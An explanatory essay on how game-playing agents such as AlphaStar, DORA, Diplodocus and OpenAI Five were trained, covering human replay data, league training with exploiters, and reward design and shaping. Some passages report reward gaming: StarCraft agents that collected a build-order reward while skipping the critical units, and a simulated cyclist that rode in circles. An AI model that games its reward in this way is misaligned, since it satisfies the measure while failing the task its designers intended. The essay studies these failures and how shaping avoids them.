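Another way to measure the contribution of human play is to train agents on human replays alone. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) did this in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, using about 1.4 million human games and giving the agents no practice games. Many of the researchers had also worked on AlphaStar.

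Some of their agents only imitated. Others used offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the results of games someone else has played. In one version, the researchers first trained a network to imitate the players and a value function to predict how their games would end. They then improved the network with policy-gradient learning on the recorded games.

The method worked only if the value function kept predicting the results of human play. When the researchers had it predict the results of the improving policy instead, the agent got better for a while and then got worse. Another version, which trained on the results of its own search, soon settled on a few actions whose value it had overestimated. An agent that learns only from recorded games can't discover such mistakes by playing new games and losing.

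Mathieu and colleagues rated their agents on a different Elo scale, on which the game's "very hard" bot is rated 1,000. Plain imitation reached 1,380, and fine-tuning on strong players' wins raised this to 1,485. The best offline agent reached 1,578. AlphaStar's fine-tuned supervised agents, which had the advantage of a separate network for each race, reached 1,545. AlphaStar Final reached 2,968.

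Four years after AlphaStar, many of the same researchers trained an agent on recorded games and their results. It was only slightly stronger than the 2019 imitators and nearly 1,400 points below the final system. Part of that gap exists because AlphaStar Final used several orders of magnitude more computation. The recordings are also limited, because they contain a tiny fraction of the possible situations and actions. Their results are a poor guide to good play because, as Mathieu and colleagues point out, the winner of a game between two weak players would lose to the loser of a game between two professionals.

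Basic competence, however, takes little human data. Mathieu and colleagues found that training on a tenth of their games gave almost the same result as training on all of them. Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) used far fewer games in *SCC*. They trained versions of StarCraft Commander (SCC), a Terran agent modelled on AlphaStar, to imitate 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 replays. At its best, each version beat the Elite bot in slightly more than 70 per cent of games. However, the version trained on the fewest replays got worse soon after its peak, and the largest set had an advantage when the team trained on bigger batches.

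Training only on strong players' games helps if enough games remain, which explains why the two projects seem to disagree about it. Wang and colleagues used about 17,000 replays of players above 5,300 MMR and reached a peak win rate of around 85 per cent, some ten points higher than with a similar number of ordinary replays. Mathieu and colleagues found that restricting the data to players above 6,000 MMR cut the win rate against their bot from 84 to 65 per cent, and that keeping only the winners' side cut it to 51 per cent, but their filter also shrank the data by a factor of more than 40. Both teams got their best imitators by training on all the data first and then fine-tuning on strong players' wins, as DeepMind had.

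The SCC result and DeepMind's ablation together show how efficiently an agent can learn from human examples. SCC's imitation agent beat the Elite bot most of the time after training on fewer than 5,000 games, while AlphaStar's reinforcement learning without human examples stayed below that bot's level after 10¹⁰ steps. The contrast is very large, though the comparison is loose because the two systems played different races and had different networks.

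Agents needed much more than imitation to reach professional level, but less training than DeepMind used. SCC kept the KL penalty and z, and each of its agents played the equivalent of 30 years of StarCraft, compared with 200 for each AlphaStar agent. In June 2020 it beat two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. Those were Terran games on a single map, and SCC played without AlphaStar's camera restriction. TStarBot-X, which used some hand-written rules, won all 24 of its games against two Master players and 11 of 12 against two Grandmasters. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, reports that its agent DI-star, also trained with supervised learning and self-play, reached the level of top-ranked players.

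### Finding good play, or choosing among ways to play

Human data might have helped AlphaStar in either of two ways. It might have solved the problem of exploration by providing examples of action sequences that the agent would almost never have found by chance. Or the game might have many workable styles of play, and the human data steered the agent towards one that is effective against people. In the first case, an agent trained without human data should fail to become good at all. In the second, it should become strong against agents trained the same way but do badly against humans.

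Exploration does not always require human examples. DeepMind's first champion Go program, AlphaGo, began by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random play and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero then learned chess and shogi without human games too.

Games like Go are much easier to learn from scratch than StarCraft. Two players who move at random will still finish a game of Go with a winner, so a program has results to learn from at the start, whereas two random StarCraft players may never destroy each other's bases. A Go program also knows the rules exactly and can search ahead before each move. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, and the network then trains towards that move, so it can learn from every move. AlphaStar did not search, and in the ablation without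 human data its reward for winning came only at the end of a game.

Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe, is a closer comparison. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, and each player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA with no human games and no shaped reward. DORA played the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk to each other.

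DORA first learned a two-player variant of Diplomacy, France against Austria. In one position from the paper, exactly two of Austria's possible actions dislodge a key French unit, and a random choice would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA found good actions by taking orders that already looked good and changing those of a few neighbouring units. This worked because a small change to a good plan is far more likely to be good than a random plan is. Over 26 games against top players of the variant, DORA scored an average of 78 per cent after a statistical correction for luck. It solved a hard exploration problem without any human examples, although, like the Go programs, it could simulate the result of each move exactly.

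The full seven-player game gave a different result. Equal players would each score 14.3 per cent on average. One copy of DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, scored 11 per cent. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1 per cent. Even two separately trained versions of DORA did badly when they played with each other, scoring 7.5 and 3.2 per cent. Diplomacy players need temporary allies, and an order to support another player's unit works only if it matches that unit's order exactly. Each training run had apparently produced its own conventions, which worked only among copies of the same agent.

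*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, used human games to keep its agent, Diplodocus, close to human conventions. Diplodocus searched for moves with a high expected score minus a penalty for departing from an imitation policy. The penalty was KL(π‖human), one of the two forms compared earlier. The search allowed for other players who stayed close to human habits, but Diplodocus applied hardly any penalty when choosing its own moves, so it could depart from those habits itself.

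An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that this combination need not sacrifice strength. In Diplomacy, search with a suitable penalty predicted human moves as accurately as imitation did, and scored far higher against the imitation policy.

The group then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game with six human players and one program. Two versions of Diplodocus came first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and DORA came 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. DORA scored 13 per cent, close to the average for the game, although the same method had beaten top players in the two-player version.

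The researchers also compared several agents in a pool of other programs. The table sets those scores beside AlphaStar's ablation.

| How human data entered | AlphaStar ablation (Elo) | Diplomacy (share of points) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 149 | 13% |
| Starting weights only | 1,020 | 15% |
| A pull towards human play throughout training | 1,400 | 28–29% |

Starting from weights trained on human games added 871 points in StarCraft but made almost no difference in Diplomacy, because self-play led the Diplomacy agent away from human conventions as training went on. This suggests that the human starting weights gave AlphaStar skills that reinforcement learning was failing to find, while the Diplomacy agents could find skills by themselves but needed something to keep them compatible with other players.

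The rating of 149 also fits the exploration explanation better. A StarCraft agent has no allies whose conventions it must share, and one that had become strong in an unusual style should at least have outscored the Very Easy bot. DeepMind's agent did not, so it had apparently not learned to play at all.

The later gains from the KL penalty and z are harder to interpret, because both explanations predict them. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) describe penalties like AlphaStar's mainly as an aid to exploration and efficient learning, rather than a way to match human partners. When training SCC, for example, Wang and colleagues wanted some agents to learn the reaper rush, a fast early attack common in human play, so that the main agents could practise against it. They found it very hard to get agents to discover the attack and carry it out well with only a reward for winning. Adding a reward for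 following a suitable z solved the problem.

Vinyals and colleagues also used human data to make AlphaStar robust against the strategies that people were likely to use. A perfect player would not need this, because a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss has a strategy that, on average, does at least as well as any opponent it faces. No trained agent has come close to playing StarCraft that well, so each has weaknesses, and practice against human strategies helps fix the ones that people would find. The ablation cannot separate this benefit from better exploration, because its test opponents were also derived from human play.

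Agents trained to stay close to human play could still use uncommon strategies. In its match against TIME, SCC built large numbers of Vikings, aircraft that can land, and fought with them on the ground, which people rarely do. Some players later adopted the strategy. SCC had the KL penalty and z throughout its training, so human data can help an agent get good enough to find strategies that are rare in the data.

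### Was human play needed?

Human play was not needed in principle. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) note that self-play could solve any finite two-player game of this kind, given enough computation and memory. The practical question is how much of each is needed, and early results were discouraging. In *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that opened the game to AI researchers, standard reinforcement learning agents reached a beginner's level on small exercises, such as controlling a few units, but made no significant progress on the full game.

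DeepMind wrote in its 2019 announcement that without some prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of a system developing successful strategies. The only published experiment supporting this judgement about exploration is the short ablation. DeepMind was also referring to prior knowledge in general, which need not come from replays. Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) observe that StarCraft agents had relied on human data to cope with an enormous number of possible actions, while OpenAI Five had relied on a carefully designed reward. Their own agent used neither, but depended on an exact simulation of each move.

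The evidence suggests that human play was necessary, at the scale DeepMind tested, for a system like AlphaStar that used no search and was rewarded only for the game's result. We don't know whether it would still have been necessary over the full 44 days or with a shaped reward. AlphaStar, SCC, TStarBot-X and DI-star all began by training on human replays, so their results don't settle the question.

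## How did AlphaStar's league work, and what did the exploiters add?

After imitation, AlphaStar learned by playing against other agents, so what it learned depended on its opponents. DeepMind drew these opponents from a league of 12 learning agents and saved copies of them. Three were main agents, which trained to beat every opponent. The other nine were exploiters, which trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

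### Why self-play can go in circles

Some StarCraft strategies beat each other in a circle. DeepMind illustrated this with three Protoss armies, made of Void Rays, Stalkers and Immortals. Void Rays fly, so they beat Immortals, which cannot shoot at aircraft. Immortals beat Stalkers because they do extra damage to armoured units. Stalkers can shoot at aircraft, and beat Void Rays. Game theorists call such a game non-transitive.

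Plain self-play can go around this circle indefinitely, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example. Uneven practice makes the problem worse. DeepMind points out that an agent tends to settle on strategies that are easier to improve and neglect the rest, even ones that would be strong with practice.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, worked out some of the mathematics behind this. They describe a game by a function φ(v, w), which is positive when agent v tends to beat agent w and negative when it tends to lose. They prove that every such game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, each agent has a rating f, and

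φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a purely transitive game, the opponent's rating lowers every candidate's score by the same amount, so the best agent is the same no matter which opponent is used for training. In a purely cyclic game, each agent's wins and losses cancel out over all possible opponents, so no agent is best overall.

One cyclic game treats each agent as a point in a disc, and agent v's payoff against agent w is φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. Agent v improves against w by moving in the direction (w₂, −w₁), at right angles to w's position. An agent that trains against its latest copy therefore circles the centre of the disc. It beats each copy it has just left, but once it is more than halfway round, it loses to the copy it started from.

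When no single agent is best, a Nash equilibrium can be used instead. In a two-player game like StarCraft, this is a mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average. If each of the three Protoss armies beats the next in 80 per cent of games, a player who picks one of the three with equal probability wins half of all games against any opponent.

Fictitious self-play is one way to approach such a mixture. The agent trains against all its past versions equally often, so it gains little from a strategy that beats only the latest one. If each new version is close to the best possible reply to the earlier ones, the mixture of all versions converges to a Nash equilibrium. DeepMind tried such methods on StarCraft, but they did not produce strong agents. One reason, according to Vinyals and colleagues, is that the agent spends many of its games on old opponents it beats almost every time.

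### Choosing opponents by difficulty

Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) also draws on past players, but unevenly. Agent A meets past player B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all the candidates C, and f turns a win rate into a weight. DeepMind kept estimates of these win rates up to date throughout training. It used two versions of f. With x for the agent's win rate, the default was (1 − x)^p, where a higher p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. The alternative was x(1 − x), which favours even matches. The table shows how often an agent would meet each of three past players, taking p = 2 as an illustration.

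| Agent's win rate against the player | Fictitious self-play | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The default weighting matters most when one rare strategy defeats an agent that beats everyone else. Suppose an agent wins 90 per cent of its games against 899 past players, but only 10 per cent against one exploiter. Under fictitious self-play, it would face the exploiter in about one game in 900. With the weight (1 − x)², it would do so in about one game in 12. If it won 99 per cent of its games against the others, 90 per cent of its matches would be against the exploiter.

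Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a smooth approximation to maximising the agent's worst result, whereas fictitious self-play maximises its average result. An agent with an excellent average can still have a weakness that any opponent who knows about it can exploit.

Playing only the hardest opponents can also waste games, because an agent that nearly always loses gets little useful feedback. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, DeepMind therefore weighted opponents by x(1 − x), where x is the agent's win rate against them. Rating systems like Elo offer a justification for this formula, because in them a small gain in skill changes the win rate in proportion to x(1 − x). Against an opponent the agent beats 99 per cent of the time, a small improvement changes the win rate about 25 times less than it does against an equal. Balduzzi and colleagues likewise note that very weak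 opponents give a learner almost no signal.

### The twelve agents

Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All 12 began as the supervised agent for their race. They differed mainly in which opponents they played and when they were reset to that supervised agent.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past rivals that still cause trouble | Current main agents, or their older copies | All past players |
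| Saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Returns to the supervised agent | Never | After every copy | After a quarter of copies, at random |

The main agents played the remaining 15 per cent of their games against past main exploiters and old copies of main agents that they could no longer beat. If there were no such opponents, they used those games for self-play too. A main exploiter that was winning fewer than 20 per cent of its games against the current main agents played half its games against their older copies, which gave it easier opponents to learn from.

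Saving copies was essential to the method. When a main exploiter finds an attack that works, its saved copy keeps using that attack after the exploiter restarts. The main agents keep meeting the copy until they can beat it. If they later start losing to it again, PFSP makes the copy a frequent opponent again.

At the full system's speed, 2 billion steps take about 11 hours. A main exploiter therefore had less than a day to find a weakness before it was reset to the supervised agent, which was trained to imitate people. A league exploiter was reset about every two days on average, as Han and colleagues also calculated. Over 44 days, this schedule implies more than 200 resets.

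Human play thus kept re-entering the league through the reset exploiters, as well as through the KL penalty and z. DeepMind said it reset the exploiters to increase diversity, because an exploiter that starts afresh may find a different weakness. But the resets also limited the search, since a main exploiter was likely to find only attacks that it could develop from human play in about a day, not ones that took a week.

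DeepMind wrote that "playing to win is insufficient" and that the league's exploiters focus on helping the main agent improve. The exploiters did serve that function, but they had the same match reward as the main agents and received no reward for a main agent's improvement. The main agents benefited because the matchmaking made them play saved copies of the exploiters.

In the league behind the December 2018 matches, by contrast, each agent had its own learning objective, which could change during training, according to DeepMind's January 2019 post. One agent might have to beat a particular rival, while another had to beat many rivals and also build more of a certain unit. New agents branched off from existing ones. DeepMind then drew agents from the league's Nash equilibrium and used a different one in each game against TLO and MaNa. In the later league, a single network for each race had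 to cope with every opponent.

### What the exploiters added

DeepMind tested the exploiters by training three leagues in its usual ablation set-up.

| League | Main agent's rating (Elo) | Population score |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The set-up in the first row also scored highest in the human-data ablation, so the gains in the two ablations are on the same scale. Exploiters added 284 points, compared with 380 for the KL penalty and 140 for z. By Vinyals and colleagues' two formulas, a 284-point lead means winning 67 to 76 per cent of games.

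The population score is one league's win rate against another when each uses the mixture of its own players that does best against the other's best mixture. For example, in rock-paper-scissors, with a tie counted as half a win, a league with only rock scores 0 against a league with all three moves, because paper always beats it. A league with rock and paper can score 33 per cent, and a league with all three can score 50. The score rises because the league has more ways to play, although no single player has become more skilful.

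AlphaStar's population score rose from 6 to 62 per cent, a much larger change than its rating shows. The exploiters therefore probably did more to fill gaps in the league than to raise the main agent's general skill. Vinyals and colleagues do not name the rival population used for these three scores, so the scores are more useful as a ranking than as win rates.

The test may also somewhat overstate the benefit of exploiters. The opponents used for the Elo ratings included 20 early league exploiters from the full league, and only the main agents trained with league exploiters had practised against players of that kind. A league with exploiters also has more agents learning, so part of the gain may come from extra computation.

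A second experiment kept the exploiters out and changed only how the main agents chose their opponents.

| Opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against its own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half latest version | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced a strong agent quickly, but on average over training, at least one past version beat it more than half the time. Adding PFSP removed this weakness but raised the rating by only 21 points. Training only against past versions was much worse than self-play, presumably because too many of them were weak.

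These results suggest that cycling is a moderate danger, at least in short runs. The worst result, 46 per cent, is close to even, and all four agents had the KL penalty and z, which may have kept them from abandoning strategies. The difference would probably be larger over 44 days, because an agent would have more past versions that it could forget how to beat.

### Did the main agents become robust?

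Vinyals and colleagues used several tests to look for cycles and weaknesses in the full league. In one, the main agents played the 17 validation agents, which followed hand-picked human strategies and took no part in league training. The main agents beat a steadily growing share of these strategies. (The figure's caption describes the reverse, validation agents beating main agents, but its axis and the main text support this reading.) The test covered only strategies similar to those in human replays, though it included some uncommon ones.

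DeepMind also calculated the league's Nash equilibrium at each point in training. It gave most of its weight to recent players. A copy of one main agent entered the equilibrium when DeepMind saved it on day 20, and dropped out five days later when newer players had overtaken it. If the league had been cycling through the same strategies, old players would have kept returning to the equilibrium.

Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time. They found around 3,000,000 cycles with at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents.

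Part of that gap exists because the league had far more exploiters than main agents. Of its almost 900 players, probably about 250 were copies of main agents. That allows about 2.6 million trios of main agents and 118 million trios with at least one exploiter. By this estimate, about one in 40 of the trios with an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with one in 13,000 among main agents, so the rate is still some 300 times higher when exploiters are involved. StarCraft clearly has many cycles, but the main agents improved with almost none among them.

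Balduzzi and colleagues explain that evidence from inside a league is limited because a player that seems to have fallen behind may belong to a cycle that nobody has yet seen in full. In a population with only rock and paper, paper looks like the best possible move until someone introduces scissors.

The main exploiters did worse and worse against the main agents as training went on, and Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind took this as a sign that the main agents had fewer weaknesses. But the exploiters may have run out of time to find weaknesses that were still there, because each had to start again from human play every day, while the main agents kept training for 44 days.

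Two groups that rebuilt the system favour the second explanation. Han and colleagues noticed that main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agents in DeepMind's published results, and suggested using the exploiters' computation elsewhere. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), trained their own copy of AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to find weaknesses. They add that AlphaStar lost games on Battle.net to uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, although DeepMind had included that attack among its validation strategies. David Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher quoted by Garisto (2019), also thought AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen.

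### The theory of training a population

League training resembles a more general method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. PSRO keeps a population of agents and records how each does against the others. It uses these results to choose a mixture of the population, trains a new agent to beat that mixture, adds it to the population and repeats. This is self-play if the mixture contains only the latest agent, and close to fictitious self-play if it weights all past agents equally.

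Balduzzi and colleagues studied two versions. The first trains each new agent against the population's Nash equilibrium. The second, called rectified Nash response, trains agents mainly against opponents they already beat, to build on each agent's strengths. In games where players divide limited resources between several contests, both did far better than self-play, and the rectified version did best.

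AlphaStar's main agents did the opposite, spending most of their PFSP games on opponents that beat them. Rectified Nash response is meant to produce a varied population, which can be useful even if every member has a weakness, but DeepMind needed one network per race that it could enter in matches, where a human opponent could attack any weakness it had. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios (2023)*, which implements both approaches for a football game, draws a similar distinction between a league's main agent, which has to beat every agent in the population, and PSRO, which trains against a subset chosen by game theory.

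*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) proposed that games like StarCraft are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill. The top is narrow at the bottom, where play is uniformly bad, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play. A population has to be large enough to cover the cycles at its own level before it can reliably move up, which helps explain why a single self-playing agent can get stuck. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021), which ran experiments on games from the 2020 paper, similarly warns that training without enough variety can end in local cycles that are easy to exploit.

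The league's results fit two explanations for why cycles were rare among AlphaStar's main agents. The agents may have been approaching the narrow end of the spinning top, where skill is high and cycles are few. Their training could also have made cycles rare, since PFSP repeatedly matched each agent with the past players it found hardest to beat.

### Later versions of the league

The later StarCraft projects mostly kept AlphaStar's main agents and changed its exploiters. Han and colleagues' first league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. At their training speed, giving exploiters as many steps as DeepMind did would have taken more than ten days for each attempt. With fewer steps, the exploiters were too weak to challenge a main agent that never restarted.

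Their solution was to let new exploiters build on earlier ones. An "adaptive evolutionary exploiter" starts from a past exploiter that wins 20 to 50 per cent of its games against the main agent, or from a supervised agent if there is no such player. Other exploiters started from supervised agents that the team had fine-tuned on replays featuring one unit or strategy, such as Mutalisks or a worker rush. In week-long comparisons, the league with these exploiters was only slightly stronger as a whole than the copy of AlphaStar's league, but its main agent was clearly stronger and its exploiters used a much wider range of units.

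Han and colleagues in effect used human replays to supply the variety that AlphaStar's exploiters had to discover. This reduced the computation needed for the search but made it depend on people to choose which strategies were worth trying.

Huang and colleagues also used z to direct their exploiters to particular strategies. Some practised the human strategies that the main agent was winning with most often. These exploiters started from the main agent's latest parameters, so they were as strong as it was from the start and could look for errors in how it controlled its units. Others started from the supervised agent and practised strategies that the main agent was failing to carry out.

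The second kind ran into a problem with AlphaStar's pseudo-reward, which uses edit distance and so gives an agent credit for most of a build order even if it leaves out the critical part. Huang and colleagues found that agents collected this reward by making the common units in z and skipping the critical ones. They instead rewarded each correct item up to the first mistake, and added a training term that pushed the agent towards the item it had missed.

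The ROA-Star system won 35 of 65 games against four professional Protoss players, who could learn its habits over repeated games. Each of its agents ran 2,400 games at a time, while each of AlphaStar's ran 16,000. ROA-Star's results can't be attributed to the exploiters alone, because it also learned to predict the opponent's strategy and received a reward for useful scouting.

### The same reward with different opponents

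Since the value of a strategy in StarCraft depends on what the other player does, "maximise the reward for winning" is an incomplete description of what AlphaStar's training pushed up. Ignoring draws, the expected match reward of a policy π is

J(π) = Σ μ(B) × (2 × P[π beats B] − 1)

where μ(B) is the share of games played against opponent B. In a purely transitive game, the same policy is best for every choice of μ. In StarCraft, changing μ can change which policy is best even if the reward stays the same.

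Which of the three Protoss armies is best depends on what opponents build. Suppose again that Stalkers beat Void Rays, Void Rays beat Immortals and Immortals beat Stalkers, each in 80 per cent of games. If 60 per cent of opponents build Void Rays and the rest divide evenly between the other two, Stalkers win 62 per cent of their games and Immortals win 38 per cent. If 60 per cent build Immortals instead, Void Rays are the best choice, winning 62 per cent, and Stalkers win only 38 per cent.

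DeepMind reports that agents in its January 2019 league first favoured risky early attacks, such as rushes with Photon Cannons or with invisible soldiers called Dark Templar. They later switched to other strategies, such as training extra workers for a stronger economy. The same result-based reward began to favour different play as new agents appeared that could defeat the early strategies.

In AlphaStar's final league, μ also depended on the agent itself. Whenever a main agent learned to beat an opponent, PFSP gave it fewer games against that opponent and more against others. In games among the three current main agents, the average match reward was always zero, because every win for one was a loss for another. The agents could therefore improve for weeks without their average reward rising, so DeepMind had to measure progress with separate tournaments.

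The exploiters' behaviour is further evidence that the reward for winning did not determine the style of play. They started from the same supervised agents as the main agents and received the same match reward, yet Vinyals and colleagues found that the exploiters moved rapidly between different combinations of units, while the main agents did not. This was probably because the exploiters faced different opponents, were reset and did not practise with z.

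The opponents also make it harder to separate the effect of reward from the effect of human play. The match result contains no human data, but the agents that produced it all descended from the supervised agent, and the exploiters were repeatedly reset to it. When a main agent learned through reward to stop an early rush that was beating it, its opponents' rush may still have come from human replays.

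Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023) showed in *Minimax Exploiter* how much opponents can matter without human data. They trained four small leagues to fight knight duels in the video game *For Honor*. All four main agents received the same reward, +10 for a win and −10 for a loss, and only the main exploiters differed. In the first league, the exploiters had the same reward as the main agent. In the second, they also got a reward for each hit they landed, and in the third, a penalty for each hit they took.

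The fourth league used the team's own method. At each step, its exploiters received

match reward − αγ × max Q

where max Q is the main agent's own estimate of how well it can do from the next position, γ is the discount factor, and α is a small weight. The exploiter thus received feedback whenever it reached a position that the main agent rated as bad for itself, without having to wait for the end of the duel.

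After equal training time, the team took the best main agent from each league and ran 1,000 duels between each pair. The main agent trained with the fourth kind of exploiter won 80 per cent of its duels against the one trained with ordinary exploiters, and at least 66 per cent against each of the others. The agent trained with hit-seeking exploiters beat the one trained with hit-avoiding exploiters 79 per cent of the time.

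Some of these differences come from the number of exploiters each main agent faced, since the fourth league produced successful exploiters fastest. But the number doesn't explain every difference. The hit-avoiding exploiters reached an 85 per cent win rate against their main agent more often than the ordinary ones did, but the main agent that faced them lost two-thirds of its duels against the one that had faced ordinary exploiters. Bairamian and colleagues compared only the best of three training runs for each league, so the exact ranking could change with more runs.

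## What was OpenAI Five rewarded for, and did the shaped reward change what it learned?

OpenAI put much of its design effort into the reward, whereas DeepMind put most of its effort into human data and the choice of opponents. At the start of the project, OpenAI team members who knew Dota 2 listed events that players generally consider good or bad and gave each a weight. Berner and colleagues report that this initial reward worked fairly well and that they made only minor changes when new versions of the game came out.

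### The reward table

These are the main entries. "Team" means that all five heroes received the full amount.

| Event | Reward | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Team |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to zero | 5 | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a dead hero | 5 | Team |
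| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | The hero |
| Gaining 1,000 experience | 2 | The hero |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Landing the last hit on a creep | −0.16 | The hero |

Each team's base has barracks, and destroying them makes the attackers' creeps stronger. A team received two-thirds of the reward for a building gradually, as the building lost health, and the last third when it was destroyed.

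Kills and last hits (the blows that kill creeps and earn their gold) help the team, but they have negative weights because they also bring gold and experience, which the table already rewards. For example, if a kill brings 300 gold and 300 experience, the hero receives a reward of 1.8 for the gold and 0.6 for the experience. The negative weight reduces the total from 2.4 to 1.8, which is still a large reward for a kill.

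Berner and colleagues say the correction lowers the total for last hits to about 0.4. An earlier version of the table, in dfarhi's *Dota Reward Function* (2018), gives last hits a weight of +0.16. Either OpenAI reversed the sign or one of the tables contains a mistake.

Health did not count evenly. For a hero with a fraction x of full health, the score was

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

multiplied by the weight of 2. Falling from full health to three-quarters cost a hero 0.25, while losing the last quarter cost 0.93. The reward therefore made a hero's last few hit points the most expensive to lose.

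### Subtracting the enemy's reward and scaling by time

OpenAI transformed these raw rewards before training on them. One step shared part of each hero's reward with its teammates. Another subtracted the enemy team's average reward from every hero's own:

new reward = own reward − average reward of the five enemies

If we ignore reward sharing and changes in health for the kill worth 1.8, the victim's −1 for dying gives its team an average of −0.2. Subtracting that average from each reward on the killer's team leaves the killer with 2.0 and each teammate with 0.2. The killer's team had an average of 0.36 before this adjustment, and subtracting that from each reward on the victim's team leaves the victim with −1.36 and each teammate with −0.36. The ten adjusted rewards add up to zero.

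Without this step, two copies of the agent could both do well by leaving each other alone and collecting gold. If every hero on the map gains 500 gold, each gets a raw reward of 3, but subtracting the enemy's average leaves zero, so a hero benefits only when its team gets ahead. As dfarhi points out, the step also rewards defence without a separate entry for it, because losing a tower now lowers the defenders' reward by as much as it raises the attackers'. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper on an agent for the similar game *Honor of Kings*, copied this approach from OpenAI.

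The other step adjusted for time. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, and a hero that struggles to kill one creep in the opening can later kill several with a single blow. Late play therefore produces far more reward, and Berner and colleagues found that without a correction, learning concentrated on it and neglected the opening. They multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(T/10 min)

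where T is the time since the game began. At 30 minutes the factor is 0.6³, or 0.216. A barracks destroyed then is worth about 1.3 instead of 6, while the win is still worth 5. At 45 minutes the barracks is worth 0.6. The order of importance therefore changes during the game: at the start a barracks would be worth more than winning, and by the half-hour it is worth about a quarter as much.

In dfarhi's earlier version, the factor applied to all rewards, including the one for winning, so a win after 20 minutes was worth nearly three times as much as a win after 40. The later version removed this direct bonus for quick wins, but an agent still got a larger reward for destroying a given building early.

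### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards can teach an agent the wrong thing. Klassen (2016) gives an example in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A cyclist starts at the first of four positions in a row, with a goal beyond the last. Each move has a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. The cyclist now gains 2 for moving forward and loses only 1 for moving back, so it can keep gaining reward forever by going back and forth.

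The example follows a real experiment. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s of the game a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any rough estimate of how good the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the additional reward

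F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. They also proved a converse. If an extra reward lacks this form, then without further assumptions about the task, it may make a worse policy look best.

In the cyclist's case, the designer can give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. With no discounting, a move forward along the row still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now brings an extra penalty of 3.

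| Route | Original reward | Bonus for moving forward | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step back and forward again on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten such detours | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the simple bonus, taking a detour increases the total reward. The potential-based reward adds 9 to every route that reaches the goal, so the straight route remains the best by the same margin.

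The general proof works the same way. Over a game of n steps, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, and the discounted total of the extra rewards comes to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The first state, s₀, is the same for every policy. If the potential Φ is zero wherever a game can end, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) no matter what the agent does. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clarifies that the agent may still earn extra reward on single steps around a loop, but cannot raise its total by looping.

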